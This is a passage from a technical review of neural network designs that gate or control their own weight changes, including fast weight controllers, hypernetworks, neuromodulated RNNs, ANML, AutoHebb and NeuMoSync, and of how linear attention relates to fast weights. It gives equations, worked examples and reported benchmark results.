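The training procedure may also have hidden some of the gate's value. For the small language models, backpropagation through time went back only 20 words. If opening the gate at the first mention of a name helped the model predict the name 50 words later, the error signal could not credit the gate for it. In the cue task, the equivalent delays were a few steps within a trial, although what the network stored in one trial could keep helping it for the rest of the episode. The language model's gate also received no reward or explicit error as input. It received only the activity of its layer at the previous step, and would have had to compute from that whether a word was surprising.

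The experiments therefore do not show how much a gate could help with language. A better test would use texts in which new facts matter hundreds of words after they first appear, train the gate over at least that distance, and compare the gated model with an ungated plastic model of the same size.

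## How does one network control the weights of another?

In *Backpropamine*, one number per step scales all the weight changes. Other designs use a separate network, the controller, which can exert much finer control. Some controllers compute the weight changes directly. Others only rescale weights that training has already set, or suppress activity in parts of a network so that further training doesn't change them.

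### Two lists of numbers for a million weights

*Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (Schmidhuber, 1991) paired a slow network with a fast one. At each step the fast network turns the input into an answer, and the slow network computes changes to the fast network's weights. Neither network has feedback connections, so no activity carries over from one step to the next, and anything the system remembers from earlier steps has to be in the fast weights.

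The obvious design gives the slow network one output for every fast weight, which soon makes the slow network unmanageably large. A fast network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so the slow network would need a million outputs. If the slow network had 1,000 inputs and a single layer, it would have a billion weights.

Schmidhuber's alternative gives the slow network one output for each sending unit of the fast network and one for each receiving unit. He called the two lists FROM and TO, and multiplied them to get the change in each weight:

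change in weight from unit a to unit b = FROM(a) × TO(b)

Two lists of 1,000 numbers specify a change to all million weights, so the single-layer slow network needs 2 million weights instead of a billion. The full grid of products is called the outer product of the two lists. Researchers now usually call the FROM list the key and the TO list the value, as in a transformer (Irie and Schmidhuber, 2022, *Learning to Control Rapidly Changing Synaptic Connections*).

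An example shows why the names "key" and "value" fit. Suppose the fast weights start at zero, the key is (0.6, 0.8) and the value is (5, −2). After the write, the weights into the first output unit are 3 and 4, and those into the second are −1.2 and −1.6. If the fast network later receives the key, it outputs (5, −2), the stored value. An input of (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the key, produces (0, 0). An input of (1, 0), which partly resembles the key, produces (3, −1.2), a weaker copy of the value. Each write stores one association, and associations with similar keys interfere with each other.

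This saving limits the changes that one write can make. Suppose the slow network has to strengthen only the connections from A to C and from B to D. All four units then need non-zero numbers, so the connections from A to D and from B to C change as well. Changing only the intended two connections takes two writes.

Schmidhuber's design has no separate gate, but the slow network can produce the same effect. If every number in the TO list is zero, the weights stay the same, and if the numbers' signs flip, the change reverses. The larger difference from *Backpropamine* is the source of the other two factors in the rule. *Backpropamine* computes the Hebbian product from the neurons' own activities, so its gate can only strengthen or weaken links between patterns that have occurred in the network. Schmidhuber's slow network generates both lists itself, so it can link patterns that have never been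 active together in the fast network. Irie and Schmidhuber still place Miconi's plastic networks in the same family, as versions in which the changing weights supplement an ordinary recurrent network.

Klaus Bergner, a student in Munich, ran two small tests for the 1991 paper. In one, the system received a stream of events A, B and C and had to switch on its output at the first B after an A, however long the gap. It learned this within 300 steps with one slow output per fast weight, and within 800 with the FROM and TO lists. The fast network had only three weights, so the lists, which held four numbers in total, did not reduce the number of outputs needed. In the other test, the system had to remember which of three spaces a car was parked in. A detector fired for a single step when the driver noted the space, and random distracting signals then arrived until the system had to name it. The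 version with one output per weight learned this within 6,000 steps. These tests show that gradient descent can train such a controller, but they are too small to show how well the design works at a useful size.

Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories*, presented the system as an alternative to recurrent networks. Its main attraction is memory capacity. A recurrent layer of 1,000 units has 1,000 numbers that change from step to step, while the fast weights between two layers of that size provide a million. Training can therefore require a lot of computer memory, because backpropagation through time uses the fast weights from every step. Storing them for 1,000 steps would take a billion numbers. Since each step only adds a known outer product, software can instead recover the earlier weights during the backward pass.

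Interest revived after *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) showed that a simplified transformer is mathematically the same system, apart from a normalising step. In some versions, the slow weights also change during use.

### Fast weights without a controller

Fast weights are older than the idea of training a network to control them. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) calculated each connection's strength by adding a fast weight to a slow one. The fast weight changed more than the slow weight in response to backpropagated errors, and it lost 1 per cent of its value after every update.

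In one experiment, a network learned 100 random associations and then five unrelated ones, which damaged its memory of the first set. Retraining it on just ten of the original associations at first improved the other 90 almost as much. Each association was spread over many connections, so retraining on a few pushed all the weights back towards their old values. The fast weights made this correction temporarily, and the five newer associations came back as the correction faded.

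Hinton and Plaut chose the learning and decay rates by hand, and every update needed a target output. The network had no signal of its own that could speed up, block or reverse the learning.

Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, removed the need for target outputs in the inner loop but kept the rates fixed. Their fast weights connect the units of a recurrent layer and change at every step:

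new fast weights = 0.95 × old fast weights + 0.5 × outer product of the layer's activity with itself

Each write fades to half its strength in about 14 steps and to a tenth in about 45. All connections share the same two constants, whereas the networks in *Differentiable plasticity* have a trained coefficient for each connection. Training can change the layer's activity, and therefore what the memory contains, but not the rule for writing.

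Even so, the fixed rule works well on a task that suits it. The network read a string of letters and digits such as c9k8j3f1, then one of the letters again, and had to name the digit paired with that letter. With 20 recurrent units, it got 1.81 per cent of the answers wrong, compared with 60.81 per cent for an LSTM with the same number of units. With 50 units, the error rates were 0 and 1.85 per cent, and with 100 units neither network made any mistakes. The fast weights helped most when the layer had too few units to hold all the pairs in its activity.

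This memory needs no decision about when to write, which Ba and colleagues consider an advantage. But as a result, the network keeps writing a pattern for as long as the pattern stays active. In a later experiment, the network had to recognise handwritten digits from a series of partial views, and Ba and colleagues gave it a signal that marked when to store a view. They set this gate by hand, but a trained controller could learn to produce a similar one.

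### Generating weights or rescaling them

A controller can also output weights instead of changes to them. Ha, Dai and Le (2016), in *HyperNetworks*, named such a controller a hypernetwork. Irie and Gershman describe "hypernetwork" as a new name for Schmidhuber's core idea, and *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) also traces the idea back to him. In both approaches, gradient descent trains one network to set another's weights, but Schmidhuber's slow network adds to the existing fast weights, while a hypernetwork computes the weights afresh.

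A static hypernetwork mainly saves parameters. Ha and colleagues used one with 4,240 parameters to generate the 12,544 weights of a layer in a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network's accuracy was 99.24 per cent, compared with 99.28 per cent when they trained the layer directly. The generated weights are the same for every input image.

The dynamic form produces different weights at every step. A small recurrent network reads the current input along with the main network's previous activity, and outputs a short list of numbers, z. In the full version, the main network's weights are a mixture of several complete sets, and z specifies how much of each to use:

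weights at this step = z₁ × first set + z₂ × second set + …

If z has four numbers and the main network has 1,000 recurrent units, the system has to store four sets of a million recurrent weights. Ha and colleagues found that the full version took too much memory for real problems.

Their practical version keeps a single set of weights and rescales it. The hypernetwork outputs one multiplier for each row of the grid, which holds all the connections into one unit. A thousand multipliers can then adjust a million weights, but the weights within a row can't change independently. If a unit receives 0.3 through one connection and 0.5 through another, a multiplier of 2 raises the total from 0.8 to 1.6, and the ratio between the two contributions stays the same. Rescaling a row is therefore equivalent to rescaling the unit's summed input, which is how the software does it. Other hypernetworks rescale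 columns, which is equivalent to rescaling the output of a sending unit. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) reports the same general movement away from generating complete sets of weights.

Ha and colleagues applied row scaling to an LSTM and tested it on predicting the next character in the Penn Treebank. The score is in bits per character, and lower is better.

| Model | Bits per character | Parameters |
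|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 1,000 units | 1.312 | 4.25 million |
| LSTM, 1,250 units | 1.306 | 6.57 million |
| LSTM with layer normalisation | 1.267 | 4.26 million |
| LSTM with hypernetwork | 1.265 | 4.91 million |
| LSTM with both | 1.250 | 4.92 million |

The hypernetwork helped far more than making the LSTM larger. But layer normalisation, a standard formula that gives a layer's inputs a fixed average and spread, helped almost as much without any controller. Most of the gain on this task may come from keeping the inputs in a good range rather than from adapting the weights to the text. Combining the two methods gave a small further gain, which suggests that their effects are not identical.

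The difference was clearer on handwriting, where the hypernetwork beat layer normalisation by a wide margin. Adding layer normalisation to the hypernetwork made the result worse. When Ha and colleagues plotted the multipliers as the model wrote, the largest changes often came between words. The hypernetwork seems to have learned to switch the main network into a different state at these points, but this did not permanently change the main network's weights.

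### Gating memory with weights that never change

If rescaling leaves nothing behind in the weights, it might seem useless for memory. Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, show why it is not. Their neuromodulated recurrent network has a main network and a smaller, slower one that controls it. The main network's recurrent weights are a sum of a few outer products, like those in Schmidhuber's writes, except that training fixes them in advance. The controller outputs a scaling factor between 0 and 1 for each:

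recurrent weights = s₁ × first outer product + s₂ × second outer product + …

In one experiment, three such factors controlled the 10,000 recurrent weights of a 100-neuron network. Each factor strengthens or weakens one pattern of connections across the whole network, and so affects how long the matching pattern of activity lasts. In a simplified version of the network, with no input and no curved activation functions, the strength w of each pattern follows a simple equation:

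change in w per unit of time = −(1 − s) × w / time constant

If the time constant is 10 steps and s is 0, only 5 per cent of the pattern is left after 30 steps. If s is 0.9, 74 per cent is left, and if s is 1, the pattern does not fade at all. Written in discrete steps, with a time constant of one step and with input restored, the equation has nearly the same form as the memory of an LSTM:

neuromodulated network: new w = s × old w + input

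LSTM: new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new content

The scaling factor s acts like the forget gate in an LSTM. The network holds the remembered item in the activity w, and s only determines how long it stays there. Costacurta and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, an LSTM can reproduce their network's behaviour.

In a test of this kind of memory, networks received a number from 0 to 24, followed by 25 integers one at a time, and then had to report the integer at the position given by the first number. The neuromodulated networks and the LSTMs succeeded, while ordinary recurrent networks with as many parameters mostly failed. For this task, the main network also sent signals back to the controller. In one trained network, some of the scaling factors switched between 0 and 1 at a time that depended on the requested position, as one would expect of gates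 that let in only one item.

The controller could also adapt existing weights to a new task. Costacurta and colleagues trained networks on three related tasks, froze the main network, and trained only the controller on a fourth. This worked as well as retraining the input weights of an LSTM. The main networks had at most about 100 neurons, so the experiments don't show how well a handful of scaling factors could control a large model.

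### Choosing which weights gradient descent will alter

In *Learning to Continually Learn*, Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues (2020) address catastrophic forgetting with A Neuromodulated Meta-Learning Algorithm (ANML). Its controller scales activity, as an LSTM's gates do, to influence lasting weight changes.

ANML has two networks that see the same image side by side. The prediction network classifies it. The neuromodulatory network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each unit that feeds the prediction network's last layer, and multiplies the unit's activity by that number. Ordinary gradient descent then changes the last layer's weights:

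change in weight = learning rate × error at the output × gated activity of the sending unit

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the error is 0.5 and the unit's activity is 0.8. With a gate of 1, the weight changes by 0.04. With a gate of 0.1, it changes by 0.004, and with a gate of 0 it does not change. A unit with a gate of 0 does not affect the current answer, and its outgoing weights do not change on the current training example.

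Beaulieu and colleagues gated activity because protecting the weights alone is not enough. In their example, an agent has separate circuits for playing chess and riding a bicycle. Learning one skill would not damage the other, but the agent would do both badly if both circuits sent commands to its muscles at once. They also built a version with a separate gate for every connection, which performed about as well but needed too many parameters. The same problem led Schmidhuber to his two lists.

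The outer loop trained the neuromodulatory network on 963 classes from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters with only 20 examples of each. In each round, the prediction network took 20 steps of gradient descent on images of one character. The outer loop then measured the prediction network's error on those images and on 64 others drawn from all the training classes, and adjusted both networks to reduce that error. This penalized gating that let the new character overwrite the old ones. After 20,000 rounds, the outer loop ended and the neuromodulatory network's weights stayed fixed.

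For the test, the prediction network learned 600 new characters, one after another. It was trained on 15 images of each character, using each image once, for a total of 9,000 updates to its last layer. Beaulieu and colleagues then evaluated it on five unfamiliar images of each character. They compared ANML with OML, an earlier method that also trains a network to avoid forgetting but has no gate. They also repeated the test with the images in mixed order, which largely removes the problem of forgetting.

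| Method | Correct after 600 classes in sequence | Correct with images in mixed order |
|---|---|---|
| ANML | 63.8% | 71% |
| OML, only the last layer learning | 44.2% | about 61% |
| OML, original form | 18.2% | about 61% |

Guessing would give less than 0.2 per cent accuracy. A network trained conventionally on the 963 earlier classes lost 99 per cent of its mixed-order accuracy when the new classes came in sequence, while ANML lost 10 per cent.

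The fairest comparison is with the better version of OML, which trails ANML by about 20 percentage points when it learns the characters one after another. It still trails by about 10 when the images are mixed and there is little forgetting to prevent. So roughly half of ANML's lead seems to come from recognizing characters better in general, and the other half from forgetting less. The OML networks also differ from ANML in other ways, such as how their layers are arranged, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate.

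Measurements inside the network support both explanations. About 53 per cent of the units feeding the last layer were active for a typical image before gating, but only 5.9 per cent were active afterwards, so any one lesson hardly changed most of that layer's weights. Gating also made the characters easier to tell apart. A simple method that compares each image with its nearest neighbours classified 57 per cent correctly using activity from before the gate and 81.1 per cent using activity from after it. Low activity alone does not explain the result, since OML had even fewer active units and forgot more.

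The protection also depends on keeping most of the system frozen. When Beaulieu and colleagues let the whole prediction network learn during the test, accuracy after 600 classes fell to 31.5 per cent. When the last layer of the neuromodulatory network could learn too, it fell to 24.7 per cent.

### Output, storage and the source of the update

These designs differ in what the controller outputs, whether a change stays in the weights, and what works out that change.

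| Design | Controller's output | Is the change stored? | Source of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and slow weights (1987) | No controller | Yes, but the fast part fades | Backpropagation from target outputs |
| Decaying fast weights (2016) | No controller | Yes, but it fades | Fixed Hebbian rule |
| *Backpropamine* | One number for all plastic connections | Yes, until the episode ends | Hebbian rule, scaled by the network's gate |
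| Fast weight controller | One number per weight, or two lists | Yes, until later writes alter it | Slow network |
| Hypernetwork | Complete weights, or a multiplier per row | No | None; it recomputes the weights or multipliers at each step |
| Neuromodulated recurrent network | One factor per outer product | No | None; it rescales fixed weights |
| ANML | One multiplier per unit | Yes, with no decay or reset | Gradient descent from labelled examples |

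A hypernetwork or a neuromodulated recurrent network stores what it learns during use only in its activity, and loses it when that activity is gone. The other designs store changes in their weights, but only ANML kept building on those changes over thousands of updates. It needed a correct label for every image and an outside procedure to turn the error into weight changes, so by the definition in the first section, it gates its learning without fully running it. *Backpropamine* and the fast weight controller compute their own updates during use, but their experiments tested memory over an episode or a short stream of events, not whether knowledge lasts through hundreds of later lessons.

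## What has learned gating been shown to improve?

Showing that a gate improves learning requires comparing a gated network with one that has the same plastic weights and feedback but no gate. *Backpropamine* came close to this comparison on its cue task. Later experiments cover a wider range of tasks, but their comparisons are often less well controlled, and some of the gains come from other parts of the design.

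### Ranking items from neighbouring pairs

Levine and colleagues tested AutoHebb on transitive inference, a task that psychologists give to people and many animals. Eight items, A to H, have a hidden order. On each trial the network receives two of them and must pick the higher-ranked one. The first 20 trials pair only neighbours, such as B and C, and the network receives feedback after each choice on whether it was right. It must then choose between items that have never been paired, such as B and E. The items are random patterns of 100 numbers that change in every episode, so the slow weights can't store the order.

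The score leaves out every pair that contains A or H. During training, A is always the right choice and H never is, so a network could handle those pairs by counting rewards. Counting doesn't help with the other pairs, because each item from B to G is right against one neighbor and wrong against the other. For example, C is right against D but wrong against B.

AutoHebb's main network has no feedback connections. After each choice, its control network receives the activity of the main network's last hidden layer and a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one, then outputs a gate between −1 and 1. The plastic weights then change by a three-factor rule. They start each episode at zero, and Levine and colleagues froze them before the test so the network could not learn from the test pairs.

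The three other tasks involved grouping, linking and new items. In the grouping task, the network learns whether the two items in some pairs belong to the same group, then has to infer the rest. For example, if A goes with B and B goes with C, then A goes with C. The linking task starts with two separate rankings, A to D and E to H. The network then sees only D and E together and has to infer that B outranks F. In the new-item task, the network sees a new item paired with one member of a known group and has to infer how the item relates to the others. The networks were trained only on plain ranking and grouping, not on the linking and new-item tasks.

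| Network | Ranking | Linking two rankings | Grouping | Grouping a new item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian rule, no gate | 0.765 ± 0.040 | 0.787 ± 0.072 | 0.717 ± 0.050 | 0.542 ± 0.010 |
| Four-part rule, no gate | 0.878 ± 0.022 | 0.838 ± 0.041 | 0.844 ± 0.015 | 0.571 ± 0.008 |
| ANML | 0.702 ± 0.011 | 0.601 ± 0.017 | 0.831 ± 0.005 | 0.736 ± 0.013 |
| AutoHebb, one gate | 0.904 ± 0.053 | 0.918 ± 0.029 | 0.945 ± 0.042 | 0.862 ± 0.042 |
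| AutoHebb, two gates | 0.986 ± 0.006 | 0.976 ± 0.009 | 0.933 ± 0.014 | 0.837 ± 0.011 |

Each figure is the share of correct answers, averaged over six trained networks, plus or minus two standard errors. Guessing would give 0.5. The four-part rule adds a term for the sender's activity alone, a term for the receiver's activity alone and a constant, like the rule Soltoggio and colleagues evolved.

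On ranking, the one-gate network did not clearly beat the best ungated network, since the margins around their scores of 0.904 and 0.878 overlap. The evidence for the gate is stronger on grouping, and strongest with the new item, where the one-gate network got 86 per cent right and both ungated networks were close to guessing. Feedback alone doesn't explain the difference, because the ungated networks received it too. After each answer, they processed the pair again with the feedback as an extra input, and the activity from this second pass drove the weight change. However, they had no signal that directly multiplied every weight change.

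### A gate simple enough to write by hand

Levine and colleagues also worked out how the ranking networks solve the task. They reduced the design to the smallest network that still worked and found that its gate depended mainly on whether the answer was right. They then replaced the trained gate with a fixed rule that set it to zero after a right answer and to a constant negative value after a wrong one. The network could still rank the items.

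This network in effect gives each item a number for its rank and subtracts one number from the other to choose. After a wrong answer, the negative gate reverses the Hebbian change, which moves both numbers:

change in each item's number = ± learning rate × difference between the two numbers

Suppose C should outrank D, but C's number is 0.05 and D's is 0.09. The network wrongly picks D. With a learning rate of 0.7, C rises by 0.028 to 0.078 and D falls by 0.028 to 0.062, which puts them in the right order. An ungated Hebbian rule would have strengthened the wrong answer. Once every neighbouring pair is in order, so is every other pair, because the ranks are points on a single line. (The actual network keeps separate numbers for items shown first and second, but the principle is the same.)

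Linking two rankings takes more than this, because if the network changed only D and E, raising D far enough could put it above C. The smallest network that could link lists had plastic weights in two successive layers. The earlier layer stores which items have appeared together, so seeing D also brings back traces of its old neighbours. The later layer can then adjust their ranks at the same time. The hand-written gate was also enough here.

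These results support using feedback to scale and reverse weight changes, but they don't show that the gate has to be learned. For ranking, a designer could have written the gate in one line, though training still had to find a set of slow weights that turns such a simple gate into useful learning. Levine and colleagues did not analyze grouping in the same way. The gate's advantage is larger there, and training may have found a subtler gate.

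### What a second gate adds

The second gate raised accuracy on ranking from 0.904 to 0.986 and made the results more consistent across training runs. It didn't help with grouping. The two-gate network has two control networks and two sets of plastic weights, and each gate scales the changes to its own set. The improvement on ranking may therefore come from the extra memory rather than the second gate.

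The equations rule this out. In these experiments the plastic weights did not decay, and the network used only the sum of the two sets, each multiplied by its own plasticity coefficients. The change in a connection's total strength is therefore:

change = (first coefficient × first gate + second coefficient × second gate) × presynaptic activity × postsynaptic activity

The learning rates are folded into the coefficients. Each connection still has a single strength that changes during the episode, but the second gate lets different connections respond to different signals. For example, a connection with coefficients of 1 and 0 changes according to the first gate, and one with coefficients of 0 and 1 changes according to the second. With a single gate, all the changes in a step are scaled up, scaled down or reversed together. If the two gates were always equal, the second set of plastic weights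 would add nothing, because one set with the combined coefficient would behave identically.

A network with two gates could represent the learning rate and the signed error separately, as the brain may do with acetylcholine and dopamine. It is unknown whether AutoHebb does this, because Levine and colleagues analysed only one-gate networks. The second gate also adds trained parameters, which may make training easier. The results don't include the natural comparison, a one-gate network with the same number of parameters.

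### Two tasks in a row

The case for two gates looks strongest when the network has to learn ranking and grouping one after the other, with no cue to tell it which task it is doing, and is tested after learning both. Levine and colleagues trained new networks for this, using both task orders and varying the number of trials.

| Network | Ranking, learned first | Grouping, learned second | Grouping, learned first | Ranking, learned second |
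|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-part rule, no gate | 0.716 | 0.519 | 0.537 | 0.663 |
| ANML | 0.630 | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.617 |
| AutoHebb, one gate | 0.700 | 0.567 | 0.548 | 0.637 |
| AutoHebb, two gates | 0.877 | 0.772 | 0.777 | 0.888 |

Only the two-gate network did well on both tasks in both orders. Its scores hardly depended on the order, so learning the second task seems to have done little damage to its performance on the first. It scored lower than when it learned each task alone, perhaps because it had to work out which task was under way, or because these networks had one layer fewer.

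The overall score for grouping also overstates how well the networks did, because they all tended to answer "different", which is the right answer for most pairs. On pairs that did belong together, the two-gate network was right only 61 to 64 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent when it learned grouping alone.

The one-gate result is less informative than it looks, because it comes from three training runs instead of six and those runs must have differed greatly to give margins as wide as ± 0.207. One gate may be enough in some runs, and the training may be unreliable.

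Gating did not eliminate forgetting in a longer test, where larger two-gate networks trained on sequences of two to four tasks had to learn ten in a row. Their average accuracy on the tasks learned so far stayed above ANML's but fell faster as the sequence went on.

### When one pair keeps coming back

Repeating one example many times in a row can damage what a network already knows. After the usual 20 ranking trials, Levine and colleagues showed three kinds of network the pair D and E another 100 times. ANML and OML, the ungated method compared with it in the previous section, became much worse at other pairs that contained D or E, falling to chance or below on some. A one-gate AutoHebb network changed very little. Its gate shrank over the first 20 or so repetitions and then stayed at about zero, although its training had never included this kind of repetition.

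This is a benefit, since a network with a constant learning rate would have kept changing its weights, but it doesn't require the network to detect the repetition. A gate that closes when answers are right will close when one easy pair keeps coming back, and Levine and colleagues themselves call this form of self-regulation trivial in their simplified network. The trained gate closed gradually instead of at the first right answer, so it probably depended on more than the feedback, perhaps on how decisive the network's answer was. A harder test would repeat a pair that the network keeps getting wrong, or give it misleading feedback.

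### A learning rate that closes during a delay

AutoHebb's comparisons change more than the gate. A cleaner one comes from Duan, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Hebbian and Gradient-Based Plasticity Enables Robust Memory and Rapid Learning in RNNs*. They added plastic weights to recurrent networks, including LSTMs, and let each network set its own learning rate, η, at every step:

new plastic weight = (1 − η) × old plastic weight + η × plasticity coefficient × update

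The rate stays between 0 and 0.2, so this gate can't reverse a change. The rate also controls forgetting. At 0.2, the network writes the new update at full speed but erases a fifth of what was there. At zero, it neither erases nor learns anything.

In the ablation, Duan and colleagues replaced the rate that the network set for itself with a fixed one. Networks with an adjustable rate learned better on a copying task, where they had to repeat a sequence of numbers after a delay, and on tasks that involved associating cues with rewards and estimating an unknown function from examples. The comparison is direct, but Duan and colleagues present it as learning curves over four runs and don't give a single measure of the gain.

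In the copying task, the rate was high while the numbers were coming in and dropped towards zero during the delay. A fixed rate of 0.1 would leave only 1.5 per cent of the stored pattern after a delay of 40 steps. So part of the gate's advantage may come from switching off a decay that the rule itself imposes. The simple rule in *Backpropamine* has no decay, so a gate would have less to correct on this kind of task.

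Duan and colleagues also tested two kinds of update. One was Hebbian. For the other, the network computed an internal error from its own outputs, including four used only for this purpose, and used backpropagation to find how each plastic weight affected that error. This calculation used a correct answer only when the task supplied one as part of the input. The outer loop trained the network to produce an internal error that was useful to reduce.

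The better update rule depended on the task. In one task, networks had to classify new images after seeing one labelled example of each of five classes. On one image collection, a plain recurrent network with a small image encoder got 39.9 per cent right without plasticity, 51.2 per cent with the gradient-based rule and 55.5 per cent with the Hebbian rule. When the network had to infer a linear function from 20 examples, its error was 0.469 without plasticity, 0.200 with the Hebbian rule and 0.108 with the gradient-based rule.

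A Hebbian rule can link an image to a label, but inferring a function requires coordinated changes across several layers. The gradient carries information back through those layers, which a better gate would not do, because a gate can only scale the update it is given. Plasticity also didn't help LSTMs with the same image encoder, which scored between 49.9 and 50.5 per cent with or without it, probably because an LSTM can already store five examples in its activity.

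### NeuMoSync scales weights, and backpropagation changes them

After learning many tasks in a row, ordinary networks often become slow to learn new ones, a failure called loss of plasticity. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of old knowledge, and either can occur without the other. *NeuMoSync* (Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) addressed loss of plasticity with a controller that outputs four numbers for every neuron.

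The design keeps a second copy of the network's weights that follows the current weights slowly, moving 0.1 per cent of the way towards them at each update. Two of the four numbers set how much each copy contributes:

weights in force = first number × current weights + second number × slow weights

The third number sets how strongly the neuron responds when its total input is negative, and the fourth is added to its output. The controller is a small transformer that takes as input the current image and a short description of each neuron, including the neuron's position and recent activity.

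NeuMoSync therefore modulates the weights the network is using, while ordinary backpropagation from labelled examples makes the weight changes. Its controller is closer to a hypernetwork or to ANML than to *Backpropamine*. The controller does affect learning indirectly. If the first number is 0.1 rather than 1, the gradient for the current weights is a tenth as large, so plain gradient descent changes them a tenth as much. But Adam, the training algorithm in the larger experiments, scales each weight's steps to offset the recent size of its gradients, which weakens the effect.

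Each benchmark is a long series of image tasks. The table gives average accuracy (%) on the training images for NeuMoSync, the best rival method in the main comparison, and ANML.

| Benchmark | What changes between tasks | NeuMoSync | Best rival | ANML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-label CIFAR-10 | Every image gets a new arbitrary label | 64.7 | 38.2 | 14.3 |
| Random-label MNIST | Every image gets a new arbitrary label | 58.7 | 36.4 | 12.3 |
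| Shuffled CIFAR-10 | Whole classes swap labels | 92.8 | 90.1 | 30.4 |
| Permuted MNIST | The pixels move to new positions | 74.4 | 69.4 | 47.2 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | New classes arrive | 78.7 | 72.5 | 80.1 |
| Split Tiny ImageNet | New classes arrive | 86.4 | 84.3 | 88.2 |

The large gains are on tasks with arbitrary labels, where nothing the network memorises for one task helps with the next, so the network must be carrying over a better way of memorising. When Razavi Rohani and colleagues restarted NeuMoSync from random weights before each task, it learned no faster than competing methods, which supports this explanation. ANML did slightly better on tasks with new classes, though it had the advantage of earlier training on similar tasks.

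### Which part of NeuMoSync earned the gain?

In ablations on random-label CIFAR-10, Razavi Rohani and colleagues replaced the controller with four learned constants per neuron, and accuracy dropped sharply. When they kept the controller but reset it after every task, with four times as much training per task to compensate, accuracy over the last tenth of the tasks was 57.9 per cent, compared with 69.3 per cent for the full system. A controller that did not apply the same function to every neuron reached only 48.5 per cent.

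But the controller achieved little with any one of its four outputs alone. When it could only scale the current weights, accuracy over those last tasks was 11.5 per cent, barely above the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The slow copy's speed also mattered. At the chosen setting, an old value loses half its influence in about 700 updates. When the copy moved ten times faster, accuracy fell to 36.6 per cent. The gain comes from combining a slow copy, adjustable neurons and a controller that coordinates them, not from gating alone.

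In an ablation, Razavi Rohani and colleagues replaced the separate scaling factors with one pair shared by the whole network, but let the controller keep adjusting each neuron's response and offset. Performance fell, most noticeably on the later tasks of shuffled CIFAR-10, but did not collapse. Like AutoHebb's ranking result, this favours finer control. It also suggests that a few shared signals might provide much of the benefit, which in a large network would use fewer resources than a signal for every neuron.

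The forgetting experiments are weaker evidence for the controller. All of them combined NeuMoSync with a replay buffer, a store of 4,000 old examples that the network keeps training on, so they do not show that modulation protects old knowledge by itself. Across four benchmarks, adding NeuMoSync to replay improved accuracy on earlier tasks by between 1 and 11.5 percentage points. The largest gain came after 20 tasks from CIFAR-100, where the combined system got 18.9 per cent right, compared with 7.4 per cent for replay alone. The smallest came on ten tasks with permuted digits, where accuracy was 64.0 per cent with NeuMoSync and 63.0 per cent without it.

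Even with the buffer, the system retained less than a fifth of the earlier answers in the CIFAR-100 series, although it reached 95.7 per cent on the last quarter of the tasks as it learned them. HAT, an older method that protects selected neurons, retained 25 per cent, though it had to be given the task that each image belonged to.

### Small networks and honest feedback

Most of these networks are tiny. AutoHebb's layers have 200 units in the main tests, and Duan and colleagues' recurrent layers have at most 768. NeuMoSync was tested on an image network of about 25.6 million parameters, where it still outperformed the methods it was compared with but took twice as long to run as the unmodified network. Training memory is a serious obstacle for designs that compute their own weight changes, as it was for Schmidhuber's fast weights. Duan and colleagues call it a barrier to using such designs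 in large language models. AutoHebb's two-task networks ran into memory limits on a single modern processor even though they are small.

The episodes are also short. AutoHebb's gate learned from episodes of a few dozen to a few hundred trials, and Duan and colleagues' copying task took at most 80 steps. Both designs then reset the plastic weights to zero. A gate error that adds a little unwanted change at each step could go unnoticed over 80 steps but become serious over a million. NeuMoSync keeps its changes through long series of tasks, but it relies on an outside training procedure to make them.

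The most important limitation may be that these experiments use reliable feedback. In AutoHebb's tasks, feedback arrives after every answer and is always correct. Duan and colleagues include the right answers in the input during the learning phase, and NeuMoSync receives a label for every image. None of these experiments shows how a learned gate would work when feedback is late, missing or false.

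Under the hand-written ranking rule, one false report can reverse a correct ranking, because the rule has no way to detect false feedback. Suppose the network correctly ranks C above D, with values of 0.09 and 0.05, and then receives feedback that its answer was wrong. The gate opens, C falls to 0.062 and D rises to 0.078. A trained gate also takes the network's activity as input, so it could in principle learn to discount feedback that conflicts with a well-established answer. AutoHebb's training did not reward this, because the feedback was always correct.

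## Do transformers already contain learned gates on a changing memory?

A transformer's weights stay fixed while it runs, but it stores a key and a value for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes. A small change in how it reads this store turns the store into a matrix of fast weights. Several recent language models make that change and add learned gates, so some transformers in use today control changes to part of their own weights.

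### Attention without the softmax

A transformer computes three lists of numbers from each token, called the key, the value and the query. To read its store, it scores each stored key by multiplying the key's numbers by the matching numbers in the current query and adding up the products. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives fractions that add up to 1. The output is the average of the stored values, weighted by these fractions.

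Without the softmax, the output is just the sum of the values, each multiplied by its score:

output = v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … + vₜ(kₜ·q)

The query q appears in every term, so it factors out:

output = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₜkₜᵀ) q = W q

Each vkᵀ is the outer product of a value and a key, the same grid of products that Schmidhuber's slow network wrote in 1991. A new token adds one more grid:

new W = old W + vkᵀ

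The network can therefore discard the keys and values and keep only W without changing its output for any input. The 2021 paper that revived interest in fast weights showed this for a closely related model whose scores still add up to 1. Irie and Gershman trace the algebra to 1964, when Aizerman and colleagues showed that a simple classifier can work either from weights or from comparisons with stored examples.

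The equivalence means that, without the softmax, a store that grows with every token is no more powerful than a matrix of fixed size. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, W has 16,384 numbers, and the store outgrows it after 64 tokens. But W can hold values for at most 128 keys before the values start to mix, because a 128-dimensional space has only 128 mutually perpendicular directions.

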